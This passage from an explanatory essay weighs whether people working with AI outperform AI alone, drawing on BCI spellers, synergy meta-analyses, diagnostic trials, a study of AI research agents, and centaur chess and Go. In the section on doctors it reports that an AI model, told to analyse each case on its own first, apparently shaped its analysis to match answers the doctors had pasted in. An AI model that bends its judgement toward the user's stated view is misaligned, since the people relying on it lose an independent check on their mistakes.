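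More often, the language model is right and recovers a letter that decoding the brain signal alone would have missed. Gorenshtein and colleagues tried to measure how much the brain signal and the language model each contribute in a preprint posted in August 2026, whose results Yesil Science's *AI corrects brain computer interface spelling errors* (2026) summarizes. They took recordings of 3,373 selections that 47 people with ALS had made with a P300 speller, a device that flashes the characters in a grid and looks in the EEG for the brain's response to the one the user is waiting for. They then decoded the recordings again with 25 language models, from simple tables of letter sequences to a model with 46.7 billion parameters.

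For each selection, they measured how far the evidence shifted the probabilities of the characters and divided this shift between the brain signal and the language model. On average, the brain signal accounted for about 91% of the shift and the language model for about 9%. In 4.4% of selections, or roughly 150, the combined system chose the right character when the brain signal alone would have chosen a wrong one. The results hardly varied among 21 of the larger language models.

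This is good evidence that people using such a speller write their own words. But the language model's median contribution was 2.9%, far below the mean of 8.6%, so it must have contributed much more in a minority of cases. The analysis also used old recordings, and users might behave differently if they could see the predictions. Someone who notices that the speller keeps finishing common words correctly may concentrate less on each letter, or choose common words to save effort.

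The 91% also depends on how much brain evidence the speller collects. With a language model, the speller can stop flashing letters sooner, which speeds up spelling but makes each choice depend more on the model's predictions. Designers choose the speed, so the same speller might range from almost entirely under the user's control to heavily reliant on prediction.

T15's speech system relies more on its language model, which has to turn uncertain sounds into whole sentences, so its mistakes can be fluent English. He rated the sentence "he was also creating a video game for killer whales" only mostly correct. Someone who heard the synthesized voice could not tell which words he had not meant. T15 can read and correct the text, so he has the final say, but this takes time and effort.

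*Prototyping Co-Control Brain–Computer Interfaces Through Brain-to-Text* finds that the confidence of current systems does not reliably distinguish their correct predictions from their mistakes, so it is not yet a good guide to when the software should ask the user. Newer designs may also make it harder to measure how much of the work the machine does. *A cross-species neural foundation model for end-to-end speech decoding* describes a single network that turns brain activity directly into sentences. In T15's system, researchers can compare the sounds the decoder detected with the sentence the language model chose, but a single network may offer no such intermediate result to inspect.

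### From letters to whole replies

The figure of 91% does not apply to systems that draft whole replies. In a P300 speller, the user chooses every character, and the language model can only make some characters more likely than others. Suppose an AI reads an incoming message and offers four replies of 30 words each, and the user picks one with her implant. Choosing among four options conveys 2 bits. At 1 bit a character, the reply contains about 150 bits, so she has supplied little more than 1% of the information.

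An analysis of that single choice could still correctly attribute 100% of it to her brain, if the implant read her selection perfectly with no help from a language model. But the analysis would not measure who wrote the reply. A fair test would also have to establish what she would have written herself, and how often none of the four replies said it.

She may not mind. Someone who communicates at six words a minute might gladly accept a reply that is nearly right if it lets her join a conversation before it moves on. But if the drafts are always polite and she wants to be rude, she must either spell out her own answer slowly or send one that is more polite than she intended.

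The implant contributes even less when the user calls an AI agent through it. Business Today reports that Neuralink is testing a version of Grok, the AI model from Musk's company xAI, that carries out a task after the user thinks "Hey Neuralink". This could be very convenient for someone who cannot speak, but a healthy person can already give an agent the same instruction aloud, and it would do the task just as well.

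## Whether a person with AI outperforms AI alone

For a healthy user, an implant would mostly be another way of telling an AI system what to do, so whether she keeps up with AI would depend on how well she and the system perform together. Experiments find that, on average, a person with AI does better than the same person alone but worse than the better of the two working alone. A person can still improve on a stronger AI system if she gets some things right that it gets wrong, and someone can tell which things those are.

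### How a weaker partner can help

Suppose an AI system gives the right answer in 90 of 100 cases and a person in 70. She is right in 6 of the 10 cases that the AI gets wrong, so the cases divide up as follows:

| | Person right | Person wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 64 | 26 | 90 |
| AI wrong | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Someone who always knew whether to believe the person or the AI would get 96 cases right, because both are wrong in only 4. So a person who scores 20 points less than the AI could still add 6 points to its score. But she could have added nothing if the AI had also been right in all 70 cases she got right.

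Now suppose she sees the AI's answers and overrides 20 of them. She is right in those 6 cases, and in the other 14 she replaces a correct answer with a wrong one. The pair scores 90 + 6 − 14 = 82, which is 12 points more than she scores alone and 8 points fewer than the AI scores alone.

Her choices of when to overrule the AI were better than chance. Exactly one of the two is right in 32 cases, and the AI is wrong in 6 of these. If she had overruled it in 20 of the 32 at random, she would have corrected only about 4 of its errors (20 × 6 ÷ 32 = 3.75). She corrected all 6, but she also replaced 14 right answers with wrong ones, so the final score was still lower than the AI's alone. To improve on the AI's score, she has to correct more of its answers than she spoils.

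Choosing between her answer and the AI's gets harder as AI improves. Suppose a better system is right in 990 of 1,000 cases and she is right in 700, again including 6 of the 10 that the system gets wrong. Exactly one of them is right in 302 cases, and she is right in only 6 of those, or about one in 50, compared with about one in five before. Even perfect choices would raise the score only from 99% to 99.6%.

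*The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists several ways people lower a team's score. They rely on the AI too much or too little, interfere in tasks it already does better, and become less vigilant after a long run of accurate answers. The AI may also provide little independent information. In the example, a person who reads the AI's answer before forming her own may start to make the same mistakes, and would then no longer be right in the 6 cases that made her useful.

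### The average across experiments

The 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of the person alone, the AI alone and the two together. The experiments yielded 370 comparisons, or effect sizes. To compare results across tasks, the researchers used Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary), with a small correction for small samples. If test scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the average score is 2.3 points lower.

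Average augmentation was 0.64, so people did considerably better with AI than without it. Average synergy was −0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07. It varied a great deal with the task and with which partner was stronger:

| Experiments | Average synergy (g) |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Decision tasks, with a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creation tasks, with open-ended answers | +0.19 |
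| Person better than AI | +0.46 |
| AI better than person | −0.54 |

The figure for creation tasks comes from only 34 effect sizes and could be due to chance, although creation tasks did differ significantly from decision tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work is easier to divide, since someone making a picture can supply the idea and leave the routine detail to the AI. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision, and then the person chose between the two answers, as in the override example. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems. Only three experiments assigned the person and the AI separate parts of the job in advance. Their average synergy was 0.22, but with so few results the true value could easily be zero.

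The meta-analysis found gains from combining people with AI where people were stronger and losses where AI was stronger, which weakens the claim that people will keep up. As AI improves, it will overtake people at more tasks, and those tasks may shift from gains to losses, as seems to have happened in human-computer chess. The meta-analysis doesn't show this shift directly, because it compares different experiments and doesn't follow one task over time.

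The standard for synergy is also demanding, because it compares the pair with whichever partner turned out to be better. An employer who doesn't yet know which partner is better might reasonably use both. MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* quotes Thomas Malone, one of the three researchers, calling the negative average "our most surprising finding". He thinks organisations need to redesign the whole process rather than just reassign tasks or give up on collaboration.

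Most of the AI systems in these experiments were much weaker than today's, and few were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, therefore repeated the exercise with generative AI only. Their data release of 26 October 2026 contains 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. The results are similar:

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
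|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative |
| Augmentation (g) | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Synergy (g) | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In 2024 the researchers hoped that generative AI would make collaboration between people and AI more fruitful. In their new analysis, pairs of a person and an AI still score below the better partner working alone, on average. Synergy was −0.20 when the researchers left out experiments with unusually extreme results.

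The new estimate of synergy is based on only the 54 of 451 experiments that tested the AI alone, and those may not be typical. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed work, which takes time to publish, so many of the experiments must have used models that are no longer among the best.

AI agents did most of the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. Vaccaro and colleagues checked 30 papers at each stage themselves and had another company's model check random samples of 30. The model found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes, but they acknowledge that different models may make similar mistakes and that larger independent checks are necessary. The close match with the 2024 results, which people compiled by hand, is somewhat reassuring.

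The new analysis found more synergy in experiments where the person and the AI handled different parts of a task. This fits the idea that people lower the combined performance mainly by second-guessing a stronger AI. But the researchers examined many such factors without correcting for multiple comparisons, and experiments that divide the work may differ from the others in other ways.

### Learning when to trust AI

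People have little chance of getting better at overriding an AI if they never find out which of their overrides were right. Berger, Burton and colleagues argue in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (December 2025, revised August 2026) that this is why the 2024 results look so discouraging. They reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis and recorded what chance participants had to learn. In a typical study, participants had one session with about 30 cases, no practice, and no feedback about which answers were correct. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave feedback in any of their conditions.

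The studies with feedback had higher synergy on average, especially when the AI also explained its answers:

| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 | +0.12 |
| Studies with AI explanations | −0.31 | +0.30 |

Of these four figures, only −0.31 clearly differs from zero. The most encouraging one, +0.30, comes from just 24 effect sizes, and its plausible range is −0.18 to +0.48. The pattern may arise because an explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, while feedback helps people learn which explanations to trust.

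None of the studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so the studies that gave feedback may have had easier tasks or better AI. Berger and colleagues tried to adjust for a dozen such differences, one at a time, and the direction of the results did not change. They still regard the finding as a correlation and want experiments that vary feedback directly.

They could also follow individual trials in three of the studies. Where the task offered useful clues about reliability, participants learned to go along with an AI system that was better than they were. This raises the pair's score towards the AI's, but to exceed it, people would also have to learn where the AI goes wrong. Outside the laboratory, people often won't get prompt and accurate feedback. An employer who rejects a job applicant on an AI system's advice, for example, rarely learns how good the applicant would have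 been.

A program can combine the person's judgement with the AI's, so that nobody has to decide which to trust, much as a BCI speller combines the brain signal with a language model. Suppose a scan shows either a tumour or a cyst, and the two are equally common. The AI gives odds of 2 to 1 for a cyst. A radiologist who hasn't seen the AI's answer gives odds of 5 to 1 for a tumour. If both state their confidence accurately and their errors are independent, the combined odds are 5 to 2 for a tumour, because the more confident judgement counts for more.

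According to Berger and colleagues, synergy is well documented when independent judgements are combined statistically in this way. So people often know something that the AI doesn't, and the problem arises when they have to decide how much weight to give its advice. But with this remedy, the person contributes an opinion and a formula makes the decision, so in Musk's terms she is useful but not in control.

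### Doctors and patients

Medicine offers some of the most detailed comparisons, because researchers can give doctors and AI the same written cases and score their diagnoses. In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians worked through difficult cases with either GPT-4 or the usual reference works. Those with GPT-4 scored about 2 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* says of this trial that "a capable model does not automatically produce a more capable clinical team".

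One explanation was that the physicians lacked skill and experience in prompting the model, so Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed a system to make collaboration easier (*From Tool to Teammate*, 2025). A trial by Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues tested a newer model, GPT-5, on difficult kidney cases (*Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, 2026). Another trial, by Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, used spoken consultations instead of written cases (*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, 2026).

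| Trial | Doctor alone | Doctor with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everett and colleagues | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |
| Cusacovich and colleagues | 62.3% | 74.6% | Not significantly different from the doctors |

Doctors did better with AI in all three trials, and none of the trials demonstrated synergy.

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, 70 doctors used a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case itself and pointed out where it agreed and disagreed with the doctor. Doctors who consulted it first scored 85%, and those who formed their own view first scored 82%. Neither score differed significantly from the AI's own, which is 90% in the paper's abstract and 87% in its results. The AI's score is based on only 30 of its responses.

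The two opinions were also less independent than planned. The AI had instructions to analyse the case by itself first, but when doctors pasted in their own answers along with the case, those answers seem, judging from the transcripts, to have influenced its analysis. An AI that follows the doctor's answer is less likely to catch mistakes in it.

The kidney trial is the clearest example of part of the AI's advantage being lost when doctors use it. The 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists, could name up to three diagnoses for each case and scored if one was correct. GPT-5 alone scored 39.9 points higher than doctors working without it. Seeing its suggestions raised doctors' scores by 20.3 points, about half the gap, which still left them 19.6 points behind GPT-5 alone.

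Like the person in the override example, these doctors too often preferred their own wrong answers to the AI's correct ones. In 178 cases, a doctor was wrong at first and GPT-5 was right, but the doctor adopted the correct answer in only 85. When the doctor was right at first and GPT-5 was wrong, the doctor switched to an incorrect diagnosis in only 1 of 69 cases. The doctors turned down so much good advice that they would have done better by copying the AI's answers. Bentegeac and colleagues warn that their written cases supplied tidy information about a single diagnosis, while real patients' records are fragmentary and full of irrelevant detail. The trial also had no randomised arm for GPT-5 alone, so GPT-5's lead is a descriptive comparison.

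Cusacovich and colleagues had 13 family doctors in Spain hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. In some of them, an AI assistant listened and displayed possible diagnoses and further questions. The doctors' accuracy rose by about 12 points with its help, and they did about as well as the assistant would have done alone. But the study was too small to tell whether doctors with the assistant were somewhat better or worse than the assistant alone. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, a fairly old model. At least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

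The assistant seemed to help by 44 points on the hardest quarter of cases and to hurt by 8 points on the easiest. This would make sense if doctors gain most from advice where they know least. However, the researchers classed a case as hard when unassisted doctors got it wrong. Some of those doctors may just have been unlucky, and if so, others would have done better on the same case even without AI. The split therefore probably exaggerates both the benefit and the harm.

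Members of the public have more trouble using AI than doctors do. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave about 1,300 people descriptions of medical situations and asked them what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. The language models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the same descriptions directly. People who used those models named one less than 35% of the time, no better than a control group who looked for answers however they normally would.

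In this trial, people gained nothing from a model that could nearly always have given them the answer. This was partly because they often left out details the model needed and did not always pick out the right suggestion from its replies. Models better than the 2024 ones in the trial may help by prompting users for the missing details. But a faster link to the model would not have helped someone who didn't know which symptoms were worth mentioning.

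Many studies report only how much AI helps people. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 participants, students using a language model found the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without one. That is a gain of 45 points, but without the model's own score, nobody can tell whether the students using it outperformed the model alone. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten peer-reviewed studies that met its criteria. Where studies tested clinicians alone, AI alone and the two together, clinicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

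### Dividing the work

If people are poor at deciding when to take advice, it may be better to decide in advance which cases go to the person and which to the AI. *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, a conference report, describes a study of 227 radiologists reading chest X-rays. The AI model was more accurate than 78% of them on one standard measure, but its help did not benefit them on average because they gave its readings too little weight. AI helped most when the radiologist was unsure and the AI's confidence was high, and did harm when the AI's confidence was low.

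Pranav Rajpurkar, who led the study, proposed letting the AI read the cases it is confident about and giving the rest to radiologists, who would see its answer only when they were unsure. Suppose an AI is confident about 80 of 100 X-rays and gets 78 of them right, but gets only 12 of the other 20 right. A radiologist who is right on 16 of those 20 would raise the total from 90 to 94, even if she would have done worse than the AI on the first 80. She could do this without judging any of the AI's answers, as long as the AI's confidence was low on the cases it was likely to get wrong.

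This arrangement helps only as long as the person handles some cases better than the AI. If a later system got 17 of the 20 difficult X-rays right, sending them to her would lower the score. She would also read far fewer X-rays than before, yet the arrangement would depend on her staying good at the difficult ones.

### What people still add

Tests that use written cases with a known answer probably overstate how well AI would do in practice. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-assisted systematic review of large language models in clinical medicine*, identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Bentegeac and colleagues report that the models outperformed people in only 33% of the review's head-to-head comparisons, and did so less often when the tasks were more realistic and the clinicians more experienced. Many of the studies tested models that newer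 ones have since surpassed, but the results are still a reason not to assume that GPT-5's 20-point lead over assisted doctors would hold in a hospital ward.

Most experiments also leave out part of what people do, because the experimenter chooses the task, supplies the relevant information and decides what counts as success. Licklider wanted people to keep this part of the work, setting the goals and judging the results. Vaccaro and colleagues note that their method excludes tasks that a person or an AI system can do only with the other. One such task is moving blocks, which neither the paralysed man nor his AI copilot could have done alone.

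In research, the division of work between people and AI is shifting. Sollini, Pini and colleagues found in *Human researchers are superior to large language models* (December 2025) that people were better than large language models at writing a medical systematic review, which gathers and assesses all the studies on a question. Less than a year later, Vaccaro and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to search for studies, select them and extract the data for their analysis. The human researchers chose the question, set the criteria for including studies and checked samples of the agents' work.

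The best evidence on research whose criteria nobody can write down beforehand comes from *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). The study used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a certain kind of model no longer resembles what it was designed for. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to work on each question, with $3,000 of credit for using the model and further credit for experiments. They could not look up the answers because the papers were not yet public. Researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the results as they would a conference submission.

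The agents did all the engineering themselves. They surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Most of the colleagues Kirgis et al. surveyed beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors. The reviewers were impressed by the literature surveys and found the agents' first ideas similar to their own. But the reviewers rejected both papers, giving them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

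The agents failed mainly in judgement. They dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents narrowed their claims and added caveats instead of reconsidering the design. The AI reviews contained many of the same objections as the human reviews, but these were mixed with minor complaints, and the agents gave both similar weight.

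An experienced researcher might have corrected this with one sentence: "Your data sets are too small to rule that idea out, so go back to it." At one bit per character, that is perhaps 70 bits, and it could have redirected days of work. A person who makes a few such judgements adds something the agents lack, even if she writes none of the code and runs none of the experiments.

Kirgis and colleagues found that AI fell short of people, but they did not test how well the two would do together. The original authors had worked on their questions for months, while the agents had six days. The reviewers also knew that AI had written the papers, and may have preferred their own approach to the problem. The study covered only two research questions, although GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from another company, failed in much the same way when run on one of them. A direct test of synergy would give a new question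 to agents alone, to researchers alone and to researchers directing the same agents, with equal time and money. Reviewers would then grade all the papers without knowing who wrote them.

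## What happened in chess and Go

People, computers and teams of the two have played chess against one another since the 1990s, so chess has the longest record of people working with machines that overtook them. For some years a person with a computer could beat the strongest computer playing alone. That advantage shrank until it was hard to find in the results. People also became better players by learning from the machines, but the machines improved much faster.

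### From Deep Blue to freestyle chess

Garry Kasparov, then world champion, beat IBM's chess computer Deep Blue in February 1996 but lost the rematch in May 1997 by 3½ to 2½, the first time a computer had won a match against a world champion. Kasparov responded by proposing "advanced chess", in which each player consults a computer during the game but still chooses every move. He hoped that combining human strategy with a computer's accurate calculation would produce better chess than anyone had seen.

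He played the first such match against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and drew 3–3. According to a history of these events by the pseudonymous forum member Ozymandias (2019), the players had 333 MHz personal computers and could use either a database of past games or an engine (a program that analyses positions), but not both at once.

Freestyle chess came next and allowed any kind of help, including several engines and several people. Eight freestyle tournaments took place online between May 2005 and April 2008, with $132,000 in prizes. Two American amateurs with several computers won the first, in a field that included grandmasters with their own computers. Ozymandias writes that the tournaments overturned the belief that a grandmaster with good hardware would always win. The amateurs were weaker chess players than the grandmasters, so they must have been better at using their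 machines.

People who work with computers this way became known as centaurs, after the half-human creatures of Greek myth. Advocates of merging like the example because the winners did not need great natural ability or a special connection to the machine. But Hydra, a chess supercomputer from Abu Dhabi, won the second tournament.

### When human help stopped adding

Chess engines became stronger than people well before human help stopped improving their play. Chess strength is measured in Elo ratings, and a player rated 400 points above an opponent should score about ten points for every one the opponent scores. One of the designers of the engine Hydra estimated its rating at above 3000, higher than any human player's. Yet in 2005 Arno Nickel, a grandmaster of correspondence chess, won two games against Hydra and drew a third in a match that lasted many months. Ratings therefore show when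 engines overtook people playing alone, but not when they overtook centaurs, which are people playing with the help of engines.

In *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone*, Ken Regan compared 850 performances by freestyle entrants with 849 by engines playing alone, all from 2005 to 2008, using a later engine, Stockfish 4, to judge the moves. Freestyle entrants accounted for 85 of the 100 performances that most often matched Stockfish's choice, but engines took slightly more of the top places when he ranked performances by smallest errors. Many of the engine games allowed more thinking time, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to the freestyle entrants. Even so, any advantage they had by 2008 was small enough to depend on the measure.

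In 2013 the economist Tyler Cowen and others thought it was getting hard to see any major advantage for centaurs. In 2017 an engine won a freestyle tournament called the Ultimate Challenge, and the best centaur came third. That was a single event, and Kasparov was still confident that year that a centaur with a suitable operator could beat the best machines.

ChessBase's *Talking modern correspondence chess* goes further and calls the centaur the strongest chess player on the planet. It was published after Google DeepMind had built AlphaZero, a program that taught itself chess by playing against itself. The article argues that AlphaZero would have struggled to win a single game against a centaur, because a centaur has spent years deepening a collection of opening moves that no engine contains. But a centaur that never lost might still draw every game, which would make it no stronger than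 AlphaZero. Computers also did most of the work on the collection, so the advantage it gives comes from preparation as much as from human judgement.

Correspondence chess has the best long-run statistics. Players send each other moves by post or through a server and have days to think about each one. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows them to use engines. CCLA, an American correspondence chess league, has counted the draws in each world championship final:

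| Final | Years | Games drawn |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1950–1953 | 25.9% |
| 10th | 1978–1984 | 43.3% |
| 16th | 1999–2004 | 54.4% |
| 20th | 2004–2011 | 67.6% |
| 25th | 2009–2013 | 75.0% |
| 30th | 2017–2019 | 93.4% |
| 32nd | 2020–2022 | 87.5% |

The slight fall in the 32nd final is misleading because one of the 17 finalists lost 13 of the 17 decisive games, according to *32nd ICCF WC statistics*, a forum post. The other finalists drew 116 of their 120 games against each other. Jon Edwards, an American, won the title on a tie-break with 2 wins and 14 draws, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. In the next final, all 55 games finished by November 2023 were draws (Uski, 2023, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final*). Nine wins appeared the following month, after one of the finalists died. Ten players eventually shared the title.

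Most games below championship level also end in draws. In ICCF's *WS/MN/A/29*, which began in February 2022, the player who came last drew 11 of his 12 games.

Edwards believes that people could still add something to the engines' play until recently. His paper *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) describes a game in which the engines of the time rated highest a move that kept an extra pawn but led to an endgame nobody could win. He chose a different move, which led to a winning endgame too far ahead for the engines to find. He thinks neural-network engines ended most such opportunities in about 2021 to 2023. They seem to have ended earlier at the very top, since 90% of the games in the final that began in 2015 were draws, according to CCLA.

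No single date fits all this evidence. In freestyle tournaments, with an hour or two for each game, human help may have stopped adding much between 2008 and 2017. When players had days for each move, their help probably stayed useful for longer.

### What the draws conceal

If both sides play chess nearly perfectly, the game will almost certainly end in a draw, so draws become more common as players improve, even without engines. The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022) reports that 75% of the games in the 1886 world championship match had a winner, compared with fewer than 25% of the slow games in Magnus Carlsen's five title matches. A long run of draws could mean that people add nothing to their engines, or that they add too little to change the result.

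Suppose an engine alone makes a losing mistake in 1 game out of 100, and a person working with it prevents half of these mistakes. Against the engine alone, the pair would win 1% of games, lose 0.5% and draw the rest. In a 16-game match, there would be a 79% chance that every game was a draw (0.985¹⁶). Even over the 136 games of a championship final, the pair could expect only one or two wins and perhaps one loss. That difference could easily be luck, so it would be hard to tell from the results that the person had halved the number of losing mistakes.

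Correspondence finals also cannot show whether a person with engines is better than an engine alone, because no engine competes alone. They show only that differences between the people no longer matter much. If human judgement still had a large effect on the result, the players with the best judgement should still regularly beat the others, as Hans Berliner did in the 1960s when he won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses.

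Edwards thinks some room for judgement remains, and argues in *Human Champion of Computer Chess* (2023) that engines are weak at long-term planning when the pawns are locked in place. In the 32nd final he tried to exploit this against Sergey Osipov by manoeuvring until Osipov had to advance a particular pawn. One step of the plan took 37 moves. The next would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and the rules let a player claim a draw after 50. Edwards had to try something else, and the game was drawn after 119 moves. He may have understood the position better than any engine, but a draw isn't evidence that he did.

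### Go players after AlphaGo

Go is a better game for measuring human progress because nearly every game has a winner. Players place stones to surround territory, and the second player usually receives compensation that includes half a point, which prevents ties. In 2016 AlphaGo, another Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. According to *Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission*, AlphaGo calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37, its most famous move.

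Professional play then improved. *Computers and chess masters* describes a study by Choi and colleagues in which the quality of individual decisions was fairly stable until early 2017, when a free engine like AlphaGo came out. Quality rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and levelled off in less than two years, about two points higher. Younger players improved considerably more than older ones.

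A natural experiment suggests that AI caused the improvement. Shin and colleagues studied Korean players who had no access to the new engines during their military service. These players did not improve significantly, while players with access did. The soldiers may also have had less time to practise, but a general rise in the standard of play can't explain the difference.

In a second study, published in *PNAS* in 2023, Shin and colleagues found that players made more novel moves after superhuman AI arrived, and that greater novelty was associated with better decisions. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* summarizes the finding as a remarkable increase in innovative opening moves in games played between 2018 and 2021, along with better moves overall.

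Some of this novelty probably came from the machines. Since 2017, human players have become much more likely to choose the same move as an AlphaGo-style program. A move copied from an engine counts as novel if no professional has played it before, so play could become both more novel and more like the machines'. Copying would still be a real gain, since a player at the board has to remember the move and recognize when it applies without help.

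These results go further than Engelbart promised, because the Go players improved even when playing without a machine. But their improvement levelled off quickly, so they seem to have learned one large lesson rather than made the compounding gains he hoped for.

### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Copying moves is a slow way to learn the ideas behind them. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to extract the ideas directly. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position it analyses as a long list of numbers. The researchers looked for simple patterns that consistently separated the numbers along AlphaZero's preferred line of play from those along inferior lines, and treated each pattern as a candidate concept.

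They then kept only concepts that were useful and new. To test usefulness, they trained an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a concept and checked whether it chose better moves in other positions of the same kind. To test novelty, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstructed the concept more accurately than patterns from human games.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part in the human test. Each tried puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

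| Grandmaster | Before | After | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

Together they went from 13 correct answers out of 52 (25%) to 24 out of 51 (47%). Their scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, to provoke a pawn advance that weakened the black king, then moved it back to the square the grandmaster had chosen. That small weakness later made a queen sacrifice possible. The grandmasters found such ideas clever but "not natural".

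Schut and colleagues call the study a proof of concept. It had only four participants and no control group that took both tests without the lesson in between. Some of the second puzzles may have been easier. The grandmasters may also have learned simply to look for strange moves, although players at their level do that anyway. Testing them in ordinary games several months later would show whether they had kept the ideas and could use them without knowing that a position had a surprising answer.

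Every concept taught to the grandmasters had first been learned by another AI system as a test. Teaching people what machines have learned can make them better players, but weaker machines can learn the same concepts, which limits how much this method can narrow the gap.

### How much faster the engines improved

In 2017 a version of AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, the top-ranked Go player, 3–0. A few months later a newer version, AlphaGo Zero, beat that version 89–11, according to *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*. A score of 89% corresponds to a lead of about 363 Elo points. AlphaGo Zero had learned entirely by playing against itself.

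No human Go player has had a rating above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. If the two ratings are comparable, the best human player should win about one game in 1,600. The ratings may not be comparable, because a program that strong can only get a meaningful rating by playing other programs. But even if the gap is off by several hundred points, people are still far behind a program from 2017, despite years of training with AI.

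The gap between unaided humans and machines therefore widened even as people improved. When Edwards used neural-network engines to check his old correspondence chess games, he found serious errors in almost all of them, including games he had been proud of.

### From board games to open-ended work

Edwards calls correspondence chess a canary in the coal mine and expects accountants, doctors and lawyers to come under similar pressure within a decade. The comparison is reasonable for tasks with clear rules and results a computer can check. AlphaGo could learn from millions of games against itself because each one ended in a clear win or loss. But a program can't run a million versions of a lawsuit or a school reform to see which works best.

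Games also leave out much of what a person might contribute. Both players want to win, and the whole position is visible on the board, so nobody has to explain to an engine what counts as winning. Centaurs could therefore remain useful for much longer in work where people must choose the goal, or where AI still lacks judgement, as was the case with the agents that wrote the rejected research papers.

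But the human gains may not carry over to other work either. A Go player can ask an engine about any move and get an answer in seconds, then test the lesson in the next game. Few jobs offer such quick and reliable feedback. *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* describes games as still a rare example of people adopting strategies that machines discovered.

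In chess, Licklider's "fairly long interim", in which people and computers achieve more together than either does alone, lasted roughly 10 to 25 years from Deep Blue's victory, depending on the kind of chess and the evidence one accepts. The interim could be longer in work without a clear winner, or much shorter where AI improves faster than chess engines did.

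## Whether working with AI builds or erodes human skill

Professional Go players learned things from AI that they could still use when playing without it. Most people who use AI at work or school are trying to finish a task, not to learn, and in several experiments, people who had used AI later did worse without it than people who had never been given it. The losses were mostly modest, and most of the experiments tested people within about an hour of using the AI. People who asked it for answers generally learned less than people who asked for hints or explanations.

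### Performance with AI and ability without it

A person's score while using AI (C) and her score afterward without it (H) can move in opposite directions. Only H affects the unaided gap, which is the AI's lead over a person working alone.

Suppose a student scores 60 alone and 90 with AI. After a year of using AI, she takes a test without it. If she scores 70, she has learned something, but if she scores 50, she has lost some of her skill. She could still score 90 with AI in either case. If her score alone fell to 50, her augmentation, the improvement that AI brings, would then rise from 30 points to 40, and a school that measured only augmentation would count her loss of skill as progress.

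Deskilling means losing an ability, which is different from learning less than one's classmates. If a student who uses AI raises her score from 60 to 63 while similar students without AI reach 70, she has missed 7 points of learning but has lost no skill. Most experiments on students and trainees measure missed learning. To detect deskilling, researchers have to test people who were already good at something, and they have mainly done so with doctors.

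### What support agents kept

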